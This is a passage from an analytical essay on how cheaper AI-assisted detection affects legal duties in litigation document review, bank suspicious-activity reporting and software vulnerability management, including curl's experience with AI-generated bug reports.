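Widespread adoption could also raise only part of the standard. Judges might decide that a party acts unreasonably if it refuses to use AI, yet still let it choose the search strings and stop at 75% recall. Every litigant would then use better tools and keep most of the savings. The history of TAR suggests this is quite likely. Fourteen years after *Da Silva Moore*, Uber was still working to a target of 75%. Courts elsewhere have been cautious too. In December 2025, ComplexDiscovery reports, Britain's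 Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta.

A better test than *Schulte* would need evidence about the documents that the search strings excluded. Suppose they exclude five million documents, and a random sample indicates that 1% of these are relevant. At $5 each, having lawyers read them all would cost $25 million, or $500 per relevant document. If AI could process and review them for 10 cents each, finding the same 50,000 relevant documents would cost $500,000, or $10 each. In a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars, it would be strong evidence that cheaper review widens the duty if a judge ordered the search because the price had fallen, and strong evidence that it doesn't if the judge accepted those figures and still refused. A ruling on Uber's recall target several months before the deadline would also have been informative.

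Individual rulings could still mislead, because litigants settle most of these questions between themselves. Agreements like the one in *Cerebras* are often on the public record, so researchers could collect several hundred from 2012 onwards and record the recall target, the size of the validation sample and whether the parties tested their search strings. They would also need an update of RAND's cost study that records how many documents each company searched as well as what it paid. If the price per document has fallen sharply while recall targets and the number of documents searched have hardly changed, the companies have kept the savings.

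## Does cheap transaction monitoring give investigators better reports?

Litigants have good reason to stop searching early, but an American bank loses very little by reporting more customers than it has to. Financial surveillance is therefore a good place to look for the large number of weak reports that Takáts's model predicts when reporting gets cheap.

### How the duties grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. A bank still has to file a currency transaction report when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, a rule that takes only addition to apply. Since 1996, banks have also filed suspicious activity reports (SARs). These require judgement, because a bank must generally file one for a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" a crime.

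The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, describes how the duties grew (FinCEN, 2026). A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, covering internal controls, a compliance officer, training and independent testing. In 2001 the Patriot Act made these programmes compulsory, added identity checks on customers, and extended the rules to businesses such as credit unions and futures brokers. In 2016 FinCEN added customer due diligence rules, which include finding out who owns a business customer.

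Cheap software explains little of this. Congress passed the Patriot Act in response to terrorism, less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Congress next overhauled the system, in a law that took effect in 2021, it complained that the rules still assumed "aging, decades-old technology" although most banks already ran sophisticated monitoring.

Inflation also tightened the rules. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the early 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $80,000 in today's money. Inflation had less effect on SARs. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that doubling both thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. Prices had risen by about 60% since 1996, so doubling the SAR threshold would have more than offset inflation, and most SARs would still have been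 filed.

Automation's main effect was to increase the share of payments that banks check. When banks relied on tellers and branch managers to notice odd behaviour, nobody examined most payments. Monitoring software scores every payment using rules or a statistical model, so a bank now has "reason to suspect" many more of its customers. The duty to report therefore applies to more customers than it did in 1996, although its wording hasn't changed.

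But fines rose over the same years, which makes it hard to say how many of the extra reports are due to software. AmSouth's $50 million penalty was large for its time. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, and Meizlish (2026), in *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine*, covers a single case nearly as large from October 2026. In Takáts's model the government should lower its fines as reporting gets cheaper, and American regulators have done the opposite. (These fines punish broad failures rather than single missed transactions, so the comparison is loose.)

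### From an alert to a report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,400 on Wednesday and $9,600 on Friday. The bank's software flags possible structuring, which means splitting up cash to avoid the report banks must file on cash transactions over $10,000. Structuring is a crime even if the money was earned legally.

An analyst checks the alert against the account's history. If the café always takes in about this much in summer, the analyst will probably close the alert. Otherwise an investigator looks at the owner's other accounts and may ask where the cash came from. Banks have worried that such questions would break the secrecy rules. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that regulators said in September that a bank may ask about the source of funds, or tell a customer that it has restricted an account over suspected fraud, as long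 as it doesn't reveal that a SAR exists.

If the investigator is still suspicious, the bank writes an account of what happened and files it, normally within 30 days of detecting the activity. The report goes into FinCEN's database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. A report may sit there for years before anyone looks up the café owner's name.

The best-known figures come from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, which surveyed 19 member banks, each with at least about $50 billion in assets. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people on this and related compliance work and spent about $2.4 billion. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. Screening for people and companies under sanctions, an extreme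 case of the base-rate problem, had a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

The institute represents large banks, which would like to spend less on compliance, and it used the survey to argue for reform. The costs look smaller as a share of operating expenses. At the 11 banks GAO examined, complying with the act took less than 1% of those expenses at each of the three largest and about 2% at each of the three smallest.

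The 4% figure counts only cases in which law enforcement contacted the bank with an inquiry. It excludes cases like that of an investigator who finds the café owner's report in the database and learns about a second account from it, but never contacts the bank. The figure also doesn't measure precision, because a report could describe a real crime that nobody had time to pursue, and no one knows what share of SARs do.

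### Counting the reports

Published totals of suspicious activity reports for the same year can differ by more than half a million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* gives 4.105 million for calendar 2025, up 8% from the year before, while FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million for fiscal 2024.

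The fiscal year runs from October to September, but that explains only a little of the gap. More important, the calendar counts leave out continuing and corrected reports. A bank may file a continuing report, under the original report's number, if the suspicious activity carries on. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, estimates that continuing and corrected reports add about 20% to the published count. That would raise 4.1 million to 4.9 million, close to FinCEN's annual total, which therefore probably includes them.

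| Period | SARs | What the count probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 4.7 million | All filings |
| Calendar 2024 | about 3.8 million | Original reports only |
| Fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | All filings |
| Calendar 2025 | 4.1 million | Original reports only |

The growth rate also depends on which count is used. Original reports grew by 8% in 2025, while FinCEN's total grew by about 2% in fiscal 2025 and by 12% over the three years from fiscal 2022. Language models became widely available during those three years, but there is no sign of an AI-driven surge up to September 2025.

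### What investigators do with the reports

Government surveys make SARs look much more useful than the banks' 4% does. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% had used reports filed under the act in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. The sample was large and representative, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. FinCEN's survey found that 91% of users who search the database consider the results valuable, but only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful.

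FinCEN also counted more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025. That is weak evidence of usefulness, because the total includes every search, whether or not it found anything. FinCEN's figures from Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators are more informative. In 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one report filed under the act, but only 11.7% of their investigations started from such a report.

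The difference between those two percentages matters a great deal for the over-reporting theory. In Takáts's model, the government uses reports to decide whom to investigate. Most of the IRS cases began some other way, and the investigators then searched the database. Millions of useless reports do little harm there, since nobody reads the database from beginning to end. The café owner's report takes up none of an investigator's time until a search brings it up.

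Too many reports would still make an archive less informative. If 80% of tax evaders and 5% of honest business owners appeared in a SAR, finding someone's name would multiply the odds of guilt by 16. If banks reported so freely that 95% of evaders and 30% of honest owners appeared, the archive would contain more of the guilty, but finding a name would multiply the odds by only about 3.

That is also why the 88.6% needs to be compared with the same percentage for similar people whom the IRS had no reason to investigate. A cash business can generate currency reports every week, and two thirds of the IRS's subjects appeared in at least one such report. The 98% conviction rate that FinCEN quotes for cases with these filings also needs a comparison, because most federal prosecutions end in a guilty plea anyway.

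Figures from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suggest that few new suspicious activity reports (SARs) concern people already under investigation. FinCEN lists five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational organised crime. The SARs that mentioned people those programmes were investigating in fiscal 2025 add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of that year's total. Other agencies also use SARs, and some of the rest will help with later cases, so 0.4% is a minimum for the share useful to investigators.

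Even successful cases take a lot of reading. Agencies reviewed 16,172 reports for the 37 prosecutions they nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, an average of 437 per case. The agencies were proud of these cases, so the reports were presumably worth the effort.

Investigators clearly value the archive, and automated monitoring has probably made it more complete. There is much less evidence that the average report has improved, because no American agency publishes a quality rating for each SAR. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which does the same job as FinCEN, rates each report it receives.

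### Italian banks under pressure

Gara and colleagues used those ratings to test whether pressure on banks leads them to file needless reports. They followed 736 Italian banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. They measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before its inspection to the quarter after. They then compared that change with the change at uninspected banks, giving more weight to banks of similar size, type, region and reporting history.

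Inspections led to about 18% more reports. The intelligence unit rates each report's risk from 0 to 5. Low-rated reports (0 to 2) rose by about 1.6 per bank per quarter, and high-rated ones by about 1.7. The share with a high rating rose by 3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The result implies an uncertainty range from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a big drop in quality is unlikely.

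The banks' own risk ratings rose more than the unit's. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they considered high-risk and only 7% more that they considered low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have been trying harder and sincerely believed they were finding worse cases, or may have wanted to look as if they were.

Almost all of the effect came from inspections that ended in disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand, because banks that passed had little reason to change.

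This is good evidence that pressure does not always produce useless reports, though supervisors did not choose banks at random, and the researchers worked for the central bank and the intelligence unit that carried out the inspections. It is weaker evidence against Takáts's model, in which heavier fines also improve reporting up to a point. The median Italian bank filed two reports a quarter, whereas the largest American banks, according to Butler, file more than 500 a day. Many of the Italian banks were probably still at the stage where pressure helps.

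An earlier period in Italy fits the theory better. In 2009 the country stopped relying on fixed criteria for suspicious transactions and asked banks to judge the risk themselves, partly to reduce useless reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 103 provinces over the next four years and concludes that banks began reporting on weaker evidence. The number of reports grew faster than banking activity, and the intelligence unit fell behind.

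| Year | Reports the unit did not analyse | Analysed reports that it dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% |

The backlog cleared after the unit installed a new computer system for receiving and screening reports. The unit also grew from 97 to 121 employees over the period. Easier screening can therefore undo at least some of the damage from easier reporting. The fall in dismissals is harder to interpret, because banks may have sent better reports or the unit may have become less inclined to dismiss them.

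The study's evidence that banks lowered their standards is also partly circular. The researchers could not observe how much suspicion a bank required before filing a report, so they inferred it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes. They then found that lower standards went with more reports, a result their measure nearly guarantees. They also had no data on missed cases, and their conclusion that banks missed fewer comes from their theoretical model. The strongest part of the study is the dismissal rates, which show a surge of poor reports that lasted about two years.

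### The Dutch exception

When the Netherlands made a similar switch from fixed criteria to judgement, Dutch banks filed fewer and better reports. A similar reform in the United States only increased the number of reports. Gara and colleagues, who summarise this earlier comparison, attribute the difference to enforcement, because Dutch supervisors preferred to educate banks about what they wanted while American supervisors relied on harsh penalties.

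Takáts would predict this, but it is one comparison between two countries that differ in their courts, their banks and the size of their financial systems. The Dutch approach would also be hard to copy, because an American bank that trusted its regulator's friendly advice would still have to worry about prosecutors and a different regulator after the next election. The Dutch case still shows that asking banks to use their judgement does not automatically lead to over-reporting.

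### Loosening the American rules

American regulators have recently moved somewhat closer to the Dutch approach. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks that cash transactions close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, so the café owner's three deposits would not be enough to require one. Banks also don't have to document every decision not to file, or carry out a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued.

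Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler that the flexibility on continuing-activity filings would not change the reported numbers, because the published counts never included them. He is right about the calendar-year counts, but FinCEN's annual total probably includes those filings, so it could fall in fiscal 2026 even if banks report just as many new suspicions.

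The larger reform is a rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026. In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had asked banks to measure success "by the volume of paperwork". The rule would separate flaws in the design of a bank's programme from flaws in how the bank carries it out, let banks put more effort into their riskiest customers, and stop examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement with their own. In July, the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal that would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated or technical ones.

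FinCEN's list of key reforms does not mention AI or set an accuracy standard for monitoring software. A bank that used AI to close alerts would presumably get the same deference as one that used older tools, if its programme as a whole was reasonable. That might encourage banks to adopt better software, but would not require them to show that it was better.

Comments on FinCEN's proposal closed on 9 June, and Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October. If regulators adopt them, a bank should have less to fear from missing one transaction, and in Takáts's model that reduces defensive filing. But the bank would still face no penalty for filing a useless report, and the fine against Bank of America will have reminded compliance officers how expensive a large failure can be. Butler still advises them to file when in doubt.

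Other requirements have also loosened. In August FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government. According to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*, the bureau also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller international transfers. Software had made such records cheaper to keep and search, which should have made the plan easier to adopt, but the administration's political aim of reducing the burden on business mattered more than the lower cost.

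More monitoring cannot make up for information that nobody collects. A bank can score every payment a shell company makes and still not know who owns the company. In December the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, published its evaluation of the United States. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that the main weaknesses include corporate transparency and the regulation of professionals outside finance.

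### If AI agents write the reports

Butler expects AI agents to cause a surge in SARs over the next two to four years. The agents would take a case from the first alert through the decision to the finished report, so a small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens. Richards predicts more reports but "not necessarily better" ones.

This is a forecast by people with long experience of the system, and nobody has yet measured the effect, but the incentives make it plausible. The 19 banks in the 2017 survey closed more than 15 million alerts that year without filing a report. If cheaper reports had led them to file on one in ten of those, their SARs would have risen from 640,000 to about 2.2 million.

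A few banks could also change the national total by themselves. If four banks that each file 500 reports a day doubled that number, they would add about 730,000 reports a year, or 15% of the current total. Butler expects other banks to follow quickly once the largest ones treat AI agents as best practice, which is how fetal monitors spread through American hospitals.

AI could instead reduce the number of reports by recognising innocent customers more reliably. An agent that compared the café's takings with those from previous summers could close the alert with more confidence than a hurried analyst. But a bank that uses the agent mainly to write reports faster has no reason to become more selective, and the current rules don't favour accuracy over speed.

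### Data that could settle it

FinCEN could record whether anyone opened each report, whether it started a case or helped with an existing one, and whether a prosecutor used it. It could then compare reports from before and after each bank adopted AI. Banks will adopt the technology at different times, so researchers could use Gara and colleagues' method, with the date of adoption in place of the date of inspection.

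Usage records alone would undervalue reports that nobody has needed yet, so FinCEN could also ask experienced investigators to rate a random sample without telling them which bank filed each report or whether AI wrote it. If about 4% of reports are valuable, reliably detecting a fall to 3% would take around 5,300 reports from each of the two periods being compared. At half an hour per report, reading them all would take about 5,300 hours, which is affordable for a system that costs 19 banks $2.4 billion a year.

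Finding out what banks miss is harder. They could borrow the elusion test from litigation and have investigators reopen a random sample of closed alerts, along with a sample of transactions that never raised one. Crime is so rare among ordinary payments that the second sample would have to be very large or concentrate on risky accounts. Investigators could also look at police cases that began without a bank's help and check what share of the suspects a bank had already reported. If that share rose after the bank adopted AI, and the ratings of its reports held steady, cheap monitoring would have given investigators better evidence. They would only have more to search if the number of reports doubled and the share stayed the same.

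## Does finding more software flaws raise the duty to fix them?

A bank has done its duty once it files a suspicious activity report, even if nobody opens it. A company that scans its own software still has work to do afterwards, because only the company or its suppliers can repair the flaws it finds. Some rules require organisations to look for flaws, and others require them to fix what they find. AI has made looking much easier, so its effect on an organisation's obligations depends largely on which duty a rule imposes.

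### How scanners find flaws

Static analysis reads a program's source code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause trouble, such as code that stores a customer's name without checking its length. Dynamic testing runs the program, gives it unusual input and watches for crashes. Composition analysis lists the ready-made components inside a program and looks each one up in a catalogue of published flaws. Every flaw in the main catalogue has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

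These methods make different mistakes. A static scanner may raise a false alarm because it fails to detect that another part of the program already limits names to 40 characters. Dynamic testing raises fewer false alarms because it observes actual crashes, but it misses flaws in any part of the program that it doesn't run. Composition analysis compares component names and version numbers, so it can flag an old version that a supplier has repaired without changing the number.

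The scanner also flags many flaws that nobody can reach. For example, a shop's website might use an image library with a flaw in how it opens one obscure file format, but accept only JPEGs. The scanner's report that the site uses a flawed library would be correct, but the shop would gain almost nothing by fixing the flaw.

Language models can follow code from one file to another, and Stenberg says they can analyze components and network protocols that older tools could not. This avoids some of the false alarms that those tools raised. But a model that analyzes code well also finds many real bugs that are not security problems, and separating these from security flaws has taken a lot of work.

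### Duties to look and duties to fix

The payment card industry was one of the first to make scanning compulsory. In December 2004, the card companies published a joint security standard that shops had to follow to take cards, and it required network scans every quarter. The current version, 4.0.1 from 2024, still requires scans only every quarter, although scanning has become far cheaper. The scans have become more thorough, however. Since March 2025, a company's internal scans have generally had to log in to its machines instead of just examining them from outside.

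The card standard also requires shops to fix certain flaws. An outside scanning company must fail any system with a flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a ten-point severity scale, and the shop must then fix the flaw and repeat the scan. Shops must install patches for critical flaws within a month. Version 4.0 of the standard extended that deadline to patches for high-severity flaws, but version 4.0.1 limited it to critical ones again.

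US federal agencies have faced progressively shorter deadlines for fixing software flaws. A 2015 directive gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. In 2019 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut this to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for high-severity flaws. In 2021 it started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were already using, and Tenable, which sells scanning tools, describes a flat 14-day deadline for newer entries. Agencies had to report their progress, but the directive did not penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A separate directive in 2022 required agencies to scan for flaws every 14 days.

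After a 2021 executive order, the White House budget office also issued a memo in September 2022 (M-22-18) requiring agencies to obtain a signed attestation from companies selling them software. The company had to declare that it used automated tools, or something comparable, to check for flaws and had a policy for handling them before release. Agencies could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the memo, which it considered unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still ask for attestations and bills of materials, but no government-wide rule requires them to. Ohm expects AI to weaken complaints about the burden of compliance, but the budget office acted on such a complaint when AI was already making this paperwork easier.

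The European Union, by contrast, has added requirements for manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, they must also test their products regularly, list the components, fix flaws "without delay", and sell nothing with "known exploitable vulnerabilities".

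The word "known" makes this rule work much like the Delaney Clause. Each newly found flaw can add to what a manufacturer must fix, without a change in the law. However, the act counts a flaw as exploitable only if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". The unreachable flaw in the shop's image library probably wouldn't count, so manufacturers will have good reason to argue about whether a flaw can be reached.

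| Rule | Duty to look | Duty to fix | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card standard | Scan every three months | Failed external scans; critical patches within a month | In force |
| US federal directives | Scan every 14 days | Three days to the next major upgrade, depending on risk | New deadlines start on 7 December 2026 |
| US supplier attestations | Declare the use of automated checks or similar | Declare a policy for fixing flaws before release | Withdrawn in January 2026 |
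| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Test regularly and list components | Fix "without delay" | Reporting in force; the rest from December 2027 |

A duty to fix known flaws doesn't work well without a duty to look for them, because it gives a company a reason not to look. The duty to look doesn't work well alone either, since a company could file the scan and do nothing.

### Three days for some flaws and years for others

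On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced its 2019 and 2021 directives with BOD 26-04. The deadline for fixing a flaw now depends on whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they could automate its use, and whether it would give them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations. Five have a three-day deadline, six have 14 days, three have 60 days, and two let the agency wait for the next major upgrade.

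| Flaw | Earlier deadline | Deadline under BOD 26-04 |
|---|---|---|
| In use by attackers, exposed, total control | Usually 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| In use by attackers, not exposed, hard to automate | Usually 14 days | 14 days |
| Not known to be in use, exposed, easy to automate, total control | 15 days if critical, 30 if high | 3 days |
| Not known to be in use, exposed, hard to automate, partial control | 15 days if critical, 30 if high | 60 days |
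| Not known to be in use, not exposed, hard to automate | None in these directives | Next major upgrade |

The directive therefore sets stricter deadlines for the most dangerous flaws and looser ones for some of the others. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. If that agency had 100,000 open flaws, it would have to fix 1,000 within three days and could leave 60,000 unfixed, perhaps for years.

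CISA's main reason for the deadline was that AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack on machines that don't yet have it (CISA, 2026). In Hand's formula, that raises the probability of harm (P) but doesn't change the burden (B). The deadline could have made sense even if scanning had become no cheaper, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that cheaper discovery raises the standard. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from the security company Checkmarx showing that the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first use in an attack fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now.

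Easier scanning has more effect on what CISA's deadlines require of cloud companies. If a company scans once a month, a new flaw goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so a three-day deadline achieves little. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, therefore called monthly scanning "insufficient". It brought forward its stricter rules from June 2027 to 7 December 2026, and will revoke the certification of any service still not following them after 7 March 2027.

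FedRAMP has also changed what a supplier has to prove. A cloud company must now assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless it has evidence that they can't. This is a higher standard of evidence in the full sense, because the company needs a better reason to leave a flaw open and can lose its federal customers if it doesn't comply. (It may still block access to a flaw instead of repairing it completely.)

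It is unclear whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), describes the timelines as "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive does not address flaws that have no patch. CISA has already set short deadlines. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order on Tuesday 27 October, covering flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

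### More flaws and a growing backlog

The CVE catalogue gained about 18,400 flaws in 2020, 25,000 in 2022, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. Most of these flaws had existed for years before anyone reported them, so the increase doesn't mean that software is getting worse.

The US National Vulnerability Database takes each new entry and adds details such as a severity score and the products affected, which many companies rely on to decide what to fix first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the database and fell behind in early 2024. NIST (2026) analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still about 6,000 fewer than arrived. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier. (NIST also puts the growth since 2020 at 263%. The yearly counts grew by only about 160%, so NIST's figure is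 probably the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total.)

In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw in its vulnerability database. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are using and to flaws in software that is especially critical or that the federal government uses. Other flaws still appear in the database, but analysts may never look at them. NIST moved its backlog of older entries into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, explained at a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

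A flaw's severity score now more often comes only from whoever submitted the flaw, and that may be the company whose product has it. This weakens rules that depend on these scores, such as the card industry's threshold of 4.0.

CISA has made similar cuts. Kovacs (2026), in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*, reported that CISA would stop publishing its weekly list of new flaws on 28 September. But in *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA also promises to tell agencies, for every CVE, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Each agency then only has to work out whether its own machines are exposed. This is a sensible use of experts, because one person can answer the first three questions once for more than a hundred agencies.

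Organisations got slower at fixing even the flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. About 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, which for the first time was a more common way in than stolen passwords.

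Those figures fit the view that a large number of findings makes people slower to deal with the important ones. But they describe 2025, before AI models began to report flaws on the scale of 2026. The catalogue also changes every year, so some of the slowdown may come from flaws that were harder to fix.

### Curl and the flood of reports

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, have described the effects of AI in unusual detail. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) that seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week, most of which described no real security problem.

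Curl used to pay a bounty for confirmed flaws, and people began submitting reports that a chatbot had made up. According to LWN, Stenberg tried a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning reporters, who could open new accounts, and shaming them publicly, which helped only a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

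Senders had much the same incentive as Takáts's bank. Suppose a bounty is worth $500 and a machine-written report has a 2% chance of earning it. The report is worth $10 on average to its sender, who will submit it if it costs $1 to produce. The sender doesn't bear the loss when maintainers waste an afternoon checking it.

Removing the bounty did not reduce the number of reports, but their quality improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports that were confirmed as flaws at 15% or 16% after curl reopened its old reporting system in March, and adds that nearly every report showed signs of AI. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg wrote that "the quality is way higher than ever before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The higher quality was in some ways worse for the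 maintainers, because they could no longer dismiss reports at a glance.

In July the curl project accepted no security reports, so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg also postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The load was worse by October, when about ten reports arrived each day for several days (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October). If each took four hours, the reports would have needed 40 hours of work a day, or nearly six hours from each of seven maintainers.

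The curl project responded by changing its disclosure rule. Security researchers normally report a flaw in private, and the maintainers keep it secret until a fix is ready. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and handles only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. The change lets more people help with the work, but gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users can install the fix.

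Secrecy may be losing its value anyway. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can work out how to exploit a flaw from public clues, so projects need to release fixes faster. If that is right, curl gave up less than it would have a few years ago.

Stenberg would like to ignore the least serious flaws but can't. If curl refuses to issue a CVE for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will issue it. The CVE then sets off scanners everywhere. If 10,000 companies each spend an hour on a flaw that could never hurt them, they lose 10,000 hours in total. Stenberg therefore aims to reject more reports on the grounds that the flaw harms no actual user.

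### The same finding can be right and useless

Anthropic's scanning programme for open-source projects gave curl 45 findings in November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining finding described the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it was supposed to fix.

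Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) described a real problem in the code, but only 11% described a security flaw. A high "true positive rate", like the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, can therefore accompany a lot of wasted work, depending on what counts as a true positive. Curl is only one project and has been heavily scrutinised, so other projects may well have more serious flaws left to find. An outside review of curl in June, apparently with OpenAI's models, gave a similar result. *Daniel's week* of 12 June mentions 22 issues, one of which the maintainers had so far confirmed as a security flaw.

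Stenberg adds that curl has "higher requirements now", so the confirmation rate is low partly because maintainers are stricter. In this case, easier checking raised the standard of evidence for the people who report flaws, not for those who fix them.

Anthropic also found a flaw that curl rated high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers had brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix it and 21 less serious flaws. When Anthropic sent another 25 findings in early December, all of low severity, the project postponed them until after its next release, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December. Curl's maintainers voluntarily did roughly what CISA requires of agencies, speeding up the fix for the dangerous flaw and letting the minor ones wait.

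Other large projects have the same problem. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

### Can AI write the fixes too?

If AI can also write and test patches for the flaws it finds, the backlog might disappear as quickly as it grew.

Some evidence supports this. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for fully automated systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and correctly patched 43. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) estimated in May that AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 merged fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. In curl's case, however, the tools helped mainly by finding flaws, and people reviewed every change.

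Patches also fail quite often. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study that found half of AI-written security patches didn't work. In the contest studied, the organisers knew exactly which flaws they had planted, which made it easier to tell whether a patch worked. Maintainers often have to work out from scratch whether a patch works.

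Suppose a maintainer needs four hours to fix a flaw by hand and one hour to review an AI's patch. If half the patches fail and the maintainer has to fix those flaws by hand, the average is three hours per flaw, which saves a quarter of the time. If each review takes two hours, the patches save no time. And if the maintainer wrongly accepts one in ten of the bad patches, about one in 11 accepted patches leaves open a flaw that people believe is fixed.

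Better models will presumably write better patches, and a reliable automated test would help even more, because it could reject failed patches before anyone read them. But work remains after a patch is written. Curl supports three older versions for paying customers, and *Daniel's week* of 23 August describes how Stenberg spent a week that month adapting 93 fixes to them with a colleague's help. For a 40-hour week, that is less than half an hour per fix, which is fairly quick. The customers still have to test and install the result, and Verizon's figures suggest that many flaws stay open at this stage.

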